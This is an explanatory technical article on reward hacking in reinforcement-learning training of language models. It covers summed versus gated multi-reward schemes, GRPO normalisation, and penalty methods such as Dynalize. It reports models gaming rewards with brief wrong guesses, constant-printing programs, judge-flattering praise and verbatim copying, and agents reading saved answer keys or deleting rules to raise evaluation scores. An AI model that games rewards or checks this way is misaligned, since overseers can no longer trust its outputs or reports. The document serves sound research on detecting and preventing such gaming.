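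## Correctness added to an easier reward: why the sum fails and what a gate changes

The judges on a panel all score the same quality, but trainers also combine rewards for different qualities, such as correctness and brevity. This can go wrong even when both rewards are accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on the average of two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens. When asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, the trained model answered "1" in eight tokens, with no working. The right answer is 4, which a copy of the model trained on correctness alone found in 205 tokens.

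Li and colleagues call this multi-reward hacking. It is a special case of reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it. Every policy that maximises the combined reward has a lower true reward than some policy that scores worse on the combination. The fault can lie entirely in how the trainer combines the rewards.

### An easy way and a hard way to earn reward

An aggregation rule is symmetric if swapping the two rewards' values doesn't change the result. Sums, plain averages and minimums are all symmetric. Under such a rule, a short wrong answer earns the same reward as a long correct one.

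Li and colleagues study a simple model with one prompt, in which each reward is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions. The easy action is a bare guess, which always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability η. The hard action is to work the problem out, which gives a correct and brief answer with probability η. Otherwise the answer is long, and it is correct with probability ρ. The third action earns neither reward.

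The number η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how often serious work succeeds. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Easy action | Hard action | Plain average pays | Gate pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct and brief | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| correct but long | 0% | 81% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| wrong but brief | 90% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| wrong and long | 0% | 9% | 0 | 0 |

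Under the plain average, the easy action earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the hard action earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. The easy action earns more because it always gets at least 0.5. If the trainers value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the easy action is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 to them, and the hard action 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.83. The plain average therefore gives the higher reward to an action worth less than a quarter as much as the other.

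The lead of the easy action is always

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (what the rule pays for one success alone, minus what it pays for none).

It disappears only if hard work always succeeds or if every guess is correct.

Theorem 1 shows that, given this preference, GRPO drives the probability of the easy action towards 1 from any starting point, even one where the policy strongly favours the hard action. The theorem assumes that the rule is symmetric, that an extra success never lowers the reward, and that one success earns more than none. It also assumes that η and ρ are both below 1 and that the policy follows the average GRPO update exactly, without sampling noise.

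The easy action can take a long time to take over. In a simulation that started with 45% of the probability on the hard action and 5% on the easy one, the hard action's probability rose at first, and the easy action took about 10,000 updates to reach 99%. The true reward rose and then fell, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, although here neither reward contained any error. With other values of η and ρ, the takeover took a million updates, far more than any real run.

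Whether the result counts as hacking depends on what the trainers want. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the hard action is better only if ρ is above 1/9. By those weights, a quick guess is the better choice on a problem that the policy almost never solves.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The remedy is a gate. Li and colleagues call theirs trust-anchored gating, and for two rewards it pays

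R_P (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

where R_P is the trusted reward (here, correctness), R_A is the auxiliary reward (here, brevity) and λ sets the size of the bonus. A wrong answer earns 0, however short it is. A correct answer earns 1/(1 + λ), and one that is also brief earns 1.

With λ = 1, the easy action in the example now earns 0.10, and the hard action still earns 0.505. The gate has removed only the 0.45 that the easy action earned from brief, wrong answers. By Theorem 2, GRPO now moves towards the hard action from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as the hard action sometimes succeeds and η is below 1.

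Other researchers had already used gates of this kind. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes an agent that searches for medical information, compares two ways of combining rewards for correctness and formatting. When the two rewards were added together, the formatting score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving, even though formatting made up only a small part of the total. When the agent earned the formatting reward only for correct answers, both scores rose.

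### Why a small weight can fail

Giving brevity a small weight in the sum, such as 0.1 against 0.9 for correctness, does not reliably fix the problem, because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel the weight, just as it can cancel the size of a small overrating. The weighting looks safe in the example because it makes the combined reward identical to the true value, and the hard action wins by 0.83 to 0.19.

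Take a group of eight answers in which two are brief and wrong and six are long and wrong. With a weight of w on brevity, the two brief answers earn w and the rest earn 0. The mean is w/4 and the standard deviation is about 0.433w, so each brief answer has an advantage of

(w − w/4) / 0.433w ≈ 1.73.

The w cancels. A weight of 0.001 would push the policy towards brief wrong answers just as hard as a weight of 0.5.

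A single correct answer in the group changes this. If one of the six long answers is correct and gets a reward of 0.9, and the two brief ones get 0.1 each, the advantage of the brief answers drops to about −0.13, while the correct answer's is +2.62. The weight on correctness therefore favors correct answers over brief ones only on problems that the policy sometimes solves.

Groups without a correct answer were common at the start of Li and colleagues' mathematics runs. The untrained 1.7B model solved 14% of the test problems in at least one of four attempts. A group of eight attempts can at most double that share, so at least 72% of groups on similar problems would contain no correct answer.

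*A-RSI* (2026), which describes a method for training models without human-labelled data, reports the same limit in its own reward. In a test on 1,000 problems, small rewards for formatting and for finishing an answer never raised a wrong answer's score above a correct one's. But they did raise some wrong answers' scores above others', and in a group with no correct answers, that difference is enough for GRPO to reinforce the higher-scoring wrong answers.

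In simulations by Li and colleagues where no answer could earn both rewards (η = 0), the safe weight on brevity depended on how hard the problem was. On easier problems (ρ ≥ 0.75), any weight below the one on correctness was safe. On harder problems (ρ = 0.2), even a weight a thousand times smaller than the one on correctness led to the easy action. Since a training set mixes easy and hard problems, no single weight is safe for all of them.

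The problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation, a step that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out. In the same simulations, training with it led to the hard action whenever the ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight was below ρ, which makes a small brevity weight useful again. Li and colleagues tried Dr. GRPO on language models only with equal weights, where it also failed, so they did not test the more promising combination of Dr. GRPO and a small brevity weight.

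### Results on mathematics

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and hard problems from the Big-Math collection. Each run lasted 500 steps, with no KL penalty and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. A program checked the final answer against the known solution. The researchers paired this check with one of two auxiliary rewards, either for answers under 200 tokens or for negative final answers. The second imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution.

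The table gives pass@4, the share of about 1,500 test problems that a policy solved at least once in four attempts. The Lagrangian constraint and per-reward normalisation are explained below.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 4B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
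| Plain average | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Per-reward normalisation | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the plain average and the brevity reward, the 4B policy's answers shrank to nine tokens, just enough for a number in the required format. It was right 20.7% of the time with one attempt and 22.0% with four, which suggests that it usually repeated the same guess. It still beat the untrained model, but that is a weak standard because the untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so it probably often ran out of space before giving an answer.

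The gate kept most of the accuracy and still made the answers shorter. On the 4B model, answers averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 after training on correctness alone. The gate also produced more answers that met both goals. With the gate, 33% of answers were correct and under 200 tokens, compared with 21% for the average of the two rewards and 12% for correctness alone.

Brevity did reduce accuracy somewhat. With a single attempt, the 4B policy trained with the gate was correct 43.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the one trained on correctness alone. About 39% of the gated 1.7B policy's answers were short and wrong, compared with roughly 7% after training on correctness alone, although the gate never rewards such answers.

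GRPO's normalisation may explain this too. If all eight answers in a group are correct and two of them are brief, the brief ones earn 1 and the others 0.5, so the brief ones again get an advantage of 1.73. Normalisation cancels λ, just as it cancelled the small weight. The gate therefore pushes hard towards short answers on problems the policy already solves reliably, and the habit could carry over to problems that need more working. Consistent with this, the 1.7B policy's accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% for values of λ from 0.25 to 4.

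A weight of 0.1 worked in one of the four cases, the 4B model with the negative-answer reward, where pass@4 was 0.616. The same weight failed on the 1.7B model. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on that model, and smaller weights only delayed the point at which almost every answer became negative. The 4B policy may have learned to solve enough problems before negative answers could spread, so that most groups contained a correct answer and the weight had an effect, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

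Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much larger model, stayed within about 2% of the correctness-only policy for most of its training on the plain average with the negative-answer reward. Its accuracy then collapsed to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone and 71.1% for the gate. If the run had stopped earlier, the average would have looked harmless at this scale.

Results with Meta's Llama models were more mixed. With the negative-answer reward, the average made both the 3B and 8B models collapse, while the gate matched correctness alone. With a brevity limit of 128 tokens, every method that shortened the answers lost accuracy. The gate reached 65.7% on the 3B model and 62.7% on the 8B model, against 76.6% for correctness alone. On the 8B model, the plain average also avoided collapse, because the policy learned to fit some reasoning into 128 tokens, and it ended between 55% and 62%, not far below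 the gate. The sum therefore does not always fail, but the reward alone is not enough to predict whether it will.

### Results on programming

The same failure occurred when the policies wrote programs. The main reward required a program to pass every test, including one with a large input. One auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs did, and the other was for running in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The table again gives pass@4.

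| Training reward | 1.7B, under 60 ms | 4B, under 60 ms | 1.7B, under 3 ms | 4B, under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness alone | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Plain average | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| Gate | 0.355 | 0.595 | 0.335 | 0.585 |

Averaging the two rewards left every policy worse than before training. In examples from both settings, the 1.7B policy's program printed a constant without reading its input. With the gate, the policy sometimes found a real improvement. In one case, it replaced a nested loop, whose running time grows with the square of the input size, with a single pass.

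The test set had only 185 problems, so the small differences between the gate and correctness alone mean little. Adding the speed reward through the gate raised the share of programs that were correct and faster than a human reference solution from 16.4% to 21.5% on the 4B model, but hardly changed it on the 1.7B model.

### Why other combinations failed

The minimum rule fails for a different reason from the average. It gives no reward for a brief wrong answer, so Theorem 1 does not cover it, but it also gives none for a long correct one. In the example with η = 0.1, the easy and hard actions both earn 0.10, so the reward does not favor working the problem out. The gate differs from the minimum only in that it also rewards correct answers that are not brief, which is enough to give the hard action a higher reward than the easy one.

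With the negative-answer reward, the minimum gives a reward only on the roughly 5% of problems with negative solutions. The 1.7B policy received so little reward that its progress stalled at 0.387. The 4B policy learned to give negative answers to most problems, presumably because every rewarded answer had been negative.

A Lagrangian constraint sets a target for one of the rewards and adjusts that reward's weight during training, raising it while the policy is below the target and lowering it once the policy exceeds the target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes an earlier use of the method by Moskovitz and others. To apply it, a trainer must first use a gold standard to find the proxy score at which the true score starts to fall, and then train the policy to reach that proxy score but not exceed it.

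Li and colleagues instead required at least half of the answers to earn the auxiliary reward for brevity. The weight on that reward started at 0.5 and, once nearly all answers were brief, fell to zero within about 20 steps. The policy then trained on correctness alone, but it did not recover. It was probably producing almost only guesses by that stage, which left few worked solutions to reinforce. This result is weak evidence about constraints in general, because the constraint set a minimum for brevity. A minimum for correctness might have worked better.

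Per-reward normalisation addresses a different weakness of the sum. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, point out that when rewards have different spreads, the one that varies most dominates GRPO's update. Their method computes a separate advantage for each reward, then adds the advantages. They trained a 3B Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With ordinary GRPO, the policy learned to answer in simple English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99 in one example. A separate judge preferred this policy's translations to the untrained model's in 35.6% of comparisons, compared with 68.8% for the policy trained with MO-GRPO.

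Normalising the rewards to equal spreads doesn't help when one is easier to earn. If a group contains no correct answer, the correctness reward contributes nothing and the brevity reward has its full effect. Normalising also cancels any weights the trainer gave the rewards beforehand. In Li and colleagues' simulation with η = 0.1, this method moved to the easy action faster than ordinary GRPO. With η = 0.2 and the same starting point, it stayed with the hard action, so it can work when the rewards are more compatible.

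Compatibility may also explain why a similar method did better elsewhere. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, normalised each reward separately, then rescaled the total across the whole batch. It trained reasoning models on mathematics with a length limit of 4,000 tokens. The 1.5B policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps. Its correctness fell at first, then recovered and kept improving. Most problems can be solved within 4,000 tokens, but 200 is often too few.

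The same study found that lowering the weight on length was unreliable. With a 7B model, reducing it from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers to AIME, a mathematics competition, exceeded the length limit. Gating the length reward, so that the policy earned it only for correct answers, worked better. Before training, the model scored 55.4% on AIME, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded the limit. Training with the ungated length reward cut that share to 0.2% but also lowered accuracy to 53.1%. With the gate, accuracy rose to 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers exceeded the limit.

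*What Broke & Why* reports a similar history for a search agent. A linear sum of several rewards led to a collapse, and a gate on correctness replaced the sum. An attempt to use GDPO also failed.

### Removing length from the reward

Earlier work tried to remove the easier reward from the grader. People who compare answers often prefer longer ones, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward length. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. It trained the sum of the two to predict people's preferences, while pushing the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality output not to. It then discarded the length output and used only the quality output as the reward.

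The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When the answers were of similar length, GPT-4 and a group of eight students preferred the resulting policies to ones trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

Some bias remained. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the new reward model's ranking matched theirs 45% of the time, up from 39% but still worse than chance. ODIN also requires that the trainers know which feature to remove and can measure it. Slides from Google DeepMind describe a later reward model meant to remove several such features, including ones nobody has identified.

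ODIN and the gate suit different goals. ODIN removes an unwanted preference for length, but it does not reward shorter answers, so it would not help a trainer who wants them.

### Choosing which reward to trust

A gate requires the trainer to decide which reward comes first. To decide, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, with smaller batches than in the main run. They measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model and trust the reward whose copy moved least. With two rewards, the two short runs need about 15% as many sampled answers as the main run.

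The measure is the reverse KL divergence per token, which averages over answers from the trained copy, as the usual KL penalty does. The forward version averages over answers from the starting model.

The direction of the divergence matters because many exploits are answers that the starting model almost never gives. Suppose a trained copy gives one such answer 5% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The forward divergence is about 0.05 nats, however rare the answer originally was, because it averages over the starting model's answers, which almost never include this one. The reverse divergence is about 0.5 nats if the answer's starting probability was one in a million, and about 1.2 nats if it was one in a trillion.

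In all eight combinations of model and auxiliary reward, correctness moved the policy least, and the auxiliary reward moved it 2.8 to 23 times as far. Choosing by forward divergence would have selected the wrong reward for the 4B model with brevity, where the divergence was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness.

The test has a serious weakness, because a small movement doesn't show that a reward is accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that at least one reward has no shortcut that is rare in the starting model. Wang's judge accepted mistakes that the policies already made often. A policy could learn to exploit a judge like that without moving far, and the test might then choose the judge as the reward to trust. In most projects the trainers know that correctness matters more than brevity, so they can set up the gate without the test.

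### When the trusted reward is itself wrong

In all these experiments, the trusted reward came from checking outputs against a known answer or a set of tests. If a fallible judge replaces that check, the gate opens for any wrong answer the judge accepts.

In the earlier example, suppose the judge accepts every correct answer and a share f of wrong ones, whether brief or long. With λ = 1, the easy action then earns 0.1 + 0.9f and the hard action earns 0.505 + 0.045f. The hard action earns more only while f is below about 47%.

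For Wang's 3B Qwen judge, f rose from 27% to 86% during training. At 27%, the easy action would earn 0.34 and the hard one 0.52, so the gate would look safe at the start. At 86%, the easy action would earn 0.87 and the hard one 0.54. The gate would then favour brief wrong answers even more strongly than the plain average did with a perfect check.

Some training methods already use a judge's grade as a gate. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which describes a method for training search agents, has a language model grade each final answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The agent earns a bonus for up to 30 tool calls, but only if the grade is above 0. A wrong answer can still earn the bonus if the judge grades it as "minimally correct".

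A check that makes no errors can also be too narrow. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies requests with added conditions that a program can verify, such as including exactly five numbers. The program checks whether an answer meets the condition, but not whether it answers the request. Training a 1.7B model on this check alone raised the share of test prompts whose conditions it met from 22% to 41%, but lowered the quality of its answers from 3.98 to 2.16, as rated by a strong judge on a scale of 1 to 10.

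The researchers then added a bonus for answers to which the starting model gave a high probability based on the request alone, and applied it only if the answer met at least one condition. Quality fell further, to 1.91. The policy had learned to repeat predictable phrases, and its answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677. This gate could not prevent that, because repetitive text can still meet a condition.

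Limiting the bonus helped. Yoon and colleagues gave a fixed bonus if an answer's probability fell within a range, which they set using the starting model's answers with and without the conditions. Answers above the range received no bonus. Quality ended at 4.01, about where it had started, but the policy met the conditions on only 29% of the prompts.

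## A judge's score combined with a rule-based check

The programs in Yoon and colleagues' experiment could not check whether an answer addressed the request. A judge can, but a policy can learn to write answers that the judge overrates. Trainers therefore often combine the two, using a fixed rule for the qualities a program can compute and a judge for the rest.

### What the rule adds

*Read Before You Use* (2026), a study of memory in models that handle both images and text, has a typical reward of this kind. A judge compares each answer with the known one and gives it 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A rule then subtracts

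½ × min(1, max(0, L − 2G) / 2G)

where L is the number of words in the policy's answer and G the number in the known answer. If the known answer has 10 words, an answer of up to 20 words loses nothing, one of 30 words loses 0.25, and one of 40 or more loses 0.5.

An answer's word count doesn't depend on how persuasive it is, so checking length would help against a policy like the one in *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026). That policy learned to fill its answers with headers, bullet points and invented "key context" sections, which added no correct facts but raised the scores GPT-4o gave them. On HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions, 59% of the policy's answers contained headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. The answers were also much longer, so a length penalty would have lowered their reward.

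The penalty depends only on length, though, so it doesn't lower the scores of short wrong answers. If the judge gives 0.75 to a wrong answer of 15 words, that answer keeps its full score, while a correct answer of 40 words ends up with 0.5.

### Predicting what a computer will return

A larger example comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team on two world models with 35 and 397 billion parameters. A world model predicts what an environment will return when an agent acts in it. If the agent types a command into a terminal, the model writes the output the terminal would show. Developers can train agents against the model instead of the real system. The two models cover seven kinds of environment, including search engines, code repositories and Android phones.

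The training data include what the real environment returned, but a program can't simply test for an exact match. A real terminal might give a process the number 18204, and a prediction of 42731 would be just as good. The Qwen team therefore used a judge, which scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Format | whether the output follows the environment's conventions |
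| Factuality | whether file contents, search results and other facts are correct |
| Consistency | whether the output agrees with itself and with earlier turns |
| Realism | whether it behaves like the real environment |
| Quality | whether it is complete without being too long |

The judge's reward is the sum of the five scores and ranges from 5 to 25.

During training, the policy began to insert praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Wang and colleagues had planted a reward for self-praise in the rubric experiments, but here self-praise appeared without one. It may be harder to spot in this task because real software also reports that an operation has succeeded.

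The team made three changes. The judge now receives only the text the policy marks as its prediction, so praise in the policy's reasoning cannot affect the score. The judge's instructions also separate content that must match exactly, such as the contents of a file, from content that only has to be plausible, such as a timestamp. Praise in content that must match exactly does not raise the score. Finally, some training examples include code that checks the prediction and returns 0 or 1, which the team rescaled to 0 or 25. The team calls this rule-based reward an anchor and combines the judge's score with it in a ratio of 9 to 1.

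If the ratio gives the weights within a single reward, the rule-based check has fairly little influence. Failing it lowers the reward by 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points, while each extra point from the judge on any dimension adds 0.9. A wrong prediction that gets one undeserved point on each of three dimensions gains 2.7 points, more than it loses by failing the check. If the ratio instead describes how many examples each signal scores, the rule applies at full weight to one example in ten, and the judge alone scores the other nine. In both cases, the rule penalises praise only if the praise makes the prediction fail the check.

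The Qwen team also tried two other rewards and rejected them because training made too little progress, not because the policy exploited them. In one, the judge saw the real output and chose whether the policy's prediction or the starting model's was closer to it. The reward could only be 0 or 1, and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely improved the policy because the judge rejected too many good predictions, and its verdicts were close to arbitrary when a prediction was almost identical to the real output.

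On the team's own benchmark, the smaller model's score rose from 47.7 to 56.4 out of 100, and the larger one's from 54.7 to 58.7. These gains come from the whole training process, which also included further pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The benchmark's judge, GPT-5.2, used the same five dimensions as the reward, so it might share some of the training judge's errors.

More convincing evidence comes from training an agent in environments simulated by the larger model. The agent's score on Claw-Eval, a separate test of everyday computer tasks, rose from 65.4 to 69.7. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, it rose only to 66.7. A model that filled its predictions with empty praise would probably have been a poor simulator. But none of these comparisons removes only the rule, so they don't show how much the rule contributed.

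### Rules that a policy can satisfy in the wrong way

A rule-based check can reward the wrong thing even though persuasive writing can't sway it. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trained small models with a reward that a program computed exactly, and the first version of that reward taught them to pad their answers. The models had to commit to a set of items that was sufficient and contained nothing unnecessary. The program gave credit for including the needed items, avoiding others, choosing a sufficient set and choosing an exact one.

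Suppose a problem needs two items. Leaving aside a small charge for gathering information, the two versions of the reward work out as follows:

| Answer | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| exactly the two items | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| both items and two unnecessary ones | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| only one of the two items | 0.43 | 0.30 |

An exact answer always scored highest. But under the first version, a policy that was unsure which items it needed scored much better by adding extra items than by risking an omission. The final version moved most of the credit to exact answers and penalized each extra item, which nearly removed that advantage.

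The researchers could make this repair because they could compute whether an answer was exact. For most text, a rule measures only something that tends to accompany a good answer. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) studied this problem in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers a question from documents retrieved by a search. Developers often evaluate such systems with reference-free judges, which aren't given a correct answer and check, for example, whether the documents support the model's answer.

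Nagori trained the policies with GRPO and GDPO, using lexical proxies instead of a judge. These are word-based measures that take little compute and stand in for what such judges score. Some of them gave credit for overlap between an answer and the documents. A policy that copies a passage word for word gets complete overlap, whether or not the passage answers the question. A judge that checks for support will probably approve the copy too, since the documents support their own sentences. The rule and the judge then make the same error, even though only the judge is a language model.

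A controlled experiment tested two possible remedies, cleaning and a capped format penalty, in a two-by-two design with six matched random seeds. The rate of verbatim copying was 0.27 with cleaning alone and 0.99 with the format penalty.

GRPO may explain how a penalty could have this effect. If every answer in a group has the maximum penalty, subtracting the group's mean cancels it, and the remaining differences in reward come from other measures, such as overlap. Copying text might also be an easy way to avoid the penalty. The copying rates alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

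The copying made the answers much less useful. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the trained policies averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the untrained models. This counts only answers that a policy stated itself. Random guessing among PubMedQA's three possible answers (yes, no and maybe) would score about 0.33, so the low figure suggests that the policies often gave no answer. Consistent with this, policies kept their accuracy when they stated an answer before copying. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more were generally less accurate (correlation −0.74).

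Nagori also found a problem with RAGAS Faithfulness, a common automatic measure that uses a language model to check an answer's claims against the documents. It returned no score for 28 to 41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7% of the untrained models' answers to the same questions. Averaging only the scored answers can therefore be misleading. Suppose the measure scores 65 of 100 copied answers at an average of 0.95, and 95 of 100 ordinary answers at an average of 0.80. The copying policy looks better, but if missing scores counted as zero, its average would be 0.62, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary answers.

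The copying occurred in three model families and on both a general and a medical benchmark. It also occurred on papers published after the models' training cutoffs, so the policies weren't just reproducing memorised text.

The obvious response is to penalise copying directly. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) tested this on a 9B Qwen3.5 policy with a faithfulness reward, which used a checker to test whether the source passages supported the answer's sentences. The table compares ordinary GRPO with a version that also penalised copying.

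| Training | Reward | Copied content | Vacuous content | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% |

The penalty reduced copying, but the policy refused to answer almost two thirds of the questions and filled its answers with empty statements. A refusal contains no claims, so it can't contain any that the passages don't support. With a KL penalty instead, copying stayed at the untrained model's level, but the answers again became shorter and emptier, and refusals increased.

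### Penalties for two known tricks

In the *Copying Is Not Grounding* experiment, the policy could still raise its reward in other ways after the trainers penalised one. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used penalties on multiple-choice medical questions, where known answers make the main reward firmer. The model has to reason inside a marked block and then choose an option. Earlier work had found that some policies avoided this by writing only the answer in the reasoning block, and others by putting their reasoning before the block.

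The reward is

R = w₁ × correctness − w₂ × leak penalty − w₃ × structure penalty

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are settings that the trainer chooses. Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, although that is a natural outcome for a policy that knows the answer and skips the required steps.

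To detect a leaked answer, a program converts the reasoning block into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for each of a set of stock phrases, such as "the correct answer is". If the block is similar enough to one of the phrases, the penalty equals the similarity. The structure penalty is a fixed amount that applies when the text before the reasoning block exceeds a set number of words.

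Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning and less reward hacking, with good accuracy. They had people and language models check the results, but the reward did not include a judge's score.

The policy would lose no reward for a trick that neither penalty covers. Suppose all three weights are 1. A right answer whose reasoning block has a similarity of 0.8 to a stock phrase gets a reward of 0.2. If the policy instead fills the block with general remarks about the patient that play no part in choosing the answer, it could get the full 1, the same as an answer with real reasoning. Adding filler around a leaked answer might also lower the similarity below the threshold. The structure penalty counts only the words before the block, so it would miss reasoning that the policy put after it.

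These possibilities follow from the formula, and the researchers did not observe them. But Lyu and colleagues did see policies switch quickly to another exploit when a rule blocked the first. The correctness check limits the damage here, since a policy can fake its reasoning and still give the right answer. If a fallible judge supplied the main reward, an unknown exploit could make the answers worse as well.

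### A test case that no honest agent can pass

Some rules can reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes one that began as a mistake. The study covers several months of work on agents that review contracts, check legal compliance and rate code. A language model repeatedly rewrote the agents' prompts and skills (their written instructions), and the system kept the versions that scored well, without training any model's weights.

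One set of 47 contract cases contained an error. To pass one of the cases, an agent had to report the full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, which no sensible reading of the contract would suggest. Yet some runs passed all 47 cases. The agents in those runs could read files and had found saved results from earlier tests, which included the expected answers. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would copy the expected text exactly. When Wahi ran the same skill without tools or saved files, it passed 68.1% of the cases. Across six sets of cases, runs that used the saved answers all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

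Wahi then began planting impossible cases on purpose, calling them canaries. A perfect score now triggers an audit instead of a promotion. This doesn't require knowing how the agent obtained the answers, so it can catch a leak the developers never considered. In training that updates weights, the trainer would also have to exclude canaries from the reward, or the policy would learn from passing them.

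A canary catches only exploits that also pass the impossible case. It would miss an agent that read the saved answers but ignored the absurd one. It would also miss an agent that had learned to get the judge's approval without access to the answers, which happened in another of Wahi's experiments. In that experiment, the system rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

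In this system, the rules can also veto a change. A program checks every proposed edit for problems such as instructions to read files, and rejects any edit that has one. A high score from the judge can outweigh a failed check with a weight of one tenth, but not a veto. Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of editing. Six were reversals after an agent's pass rate fell. This rule still depends on a judge, because a judge decides what counts as a pass on the free-form contract tasks.

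The count also includes a case that the rules had made worse. The system replaced the whole rubric of a code-rating judge with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning scores in the expected format. The program that read its output then filled in a default score of 3 every time. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier scores, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as an improvement. According to Wahi, only a human audit caught the problem.

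A fixed check can also enforce a wrong reference answer. In one set of cases, a bug in the program that loaded human labels marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the evaluation counted this as an error. To raise the score, the system deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A canary would not have revealed the problem, because the agent was matching a wrong label, not passing an impossible case.

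## A reward model with penalties from a second model

Tarek and Beheshti could write fixed penalties because they started from a list of known tricks. Trainers who use a reward model for fiction or counselling seldom have such a list, and they would still need one even with a good reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with answer length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as new biases towards the styles of particular models and towards answers in a particular position.

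*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynalize, a method in which a language model writes the penalties during training. Dynalize still uses the reward model to measure quality, but subtracts points for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to reward.

### How the list of penalties changes

The policy, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, writes 512 answers per step, 16 for each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, GLM 5.2, a large model, reads 32 answers from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts. It also sees each answer's score and whether that score is above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring answers, since the reward model already discourages whatever the low-scoring ones do.

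If GLM 5.2 finds the same flaw under at least two prompts, it writes a penalty with a short title and a description that a judge can check against a single answer. Another check rejects proposals that repeat an existing penalty, and each round adds at most one new penalty. A smaller Qwen3.6 model then judges every answer against the whole list in a single pass. A penalty is removed from the list when no sampled answer triggers it. GLM 5.2 runs in the background, so it does not delay training.

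The policy trains on

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of active penalties the answer triggers)

with λ set to 0.5. By the standard formula for reward models, a lead of 0.5 means a 62% chance that a person prefers the answer, so one penalty cancels a slight preference. Suppose a counselling reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks two questions at once, while a plainer reply scores 0.8. With both penalties active, the first reply drops to 0.4 and loses. Dynalize uses a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so a penalty keeps its size in every group, unlike the small weights in the experiments on brevity.

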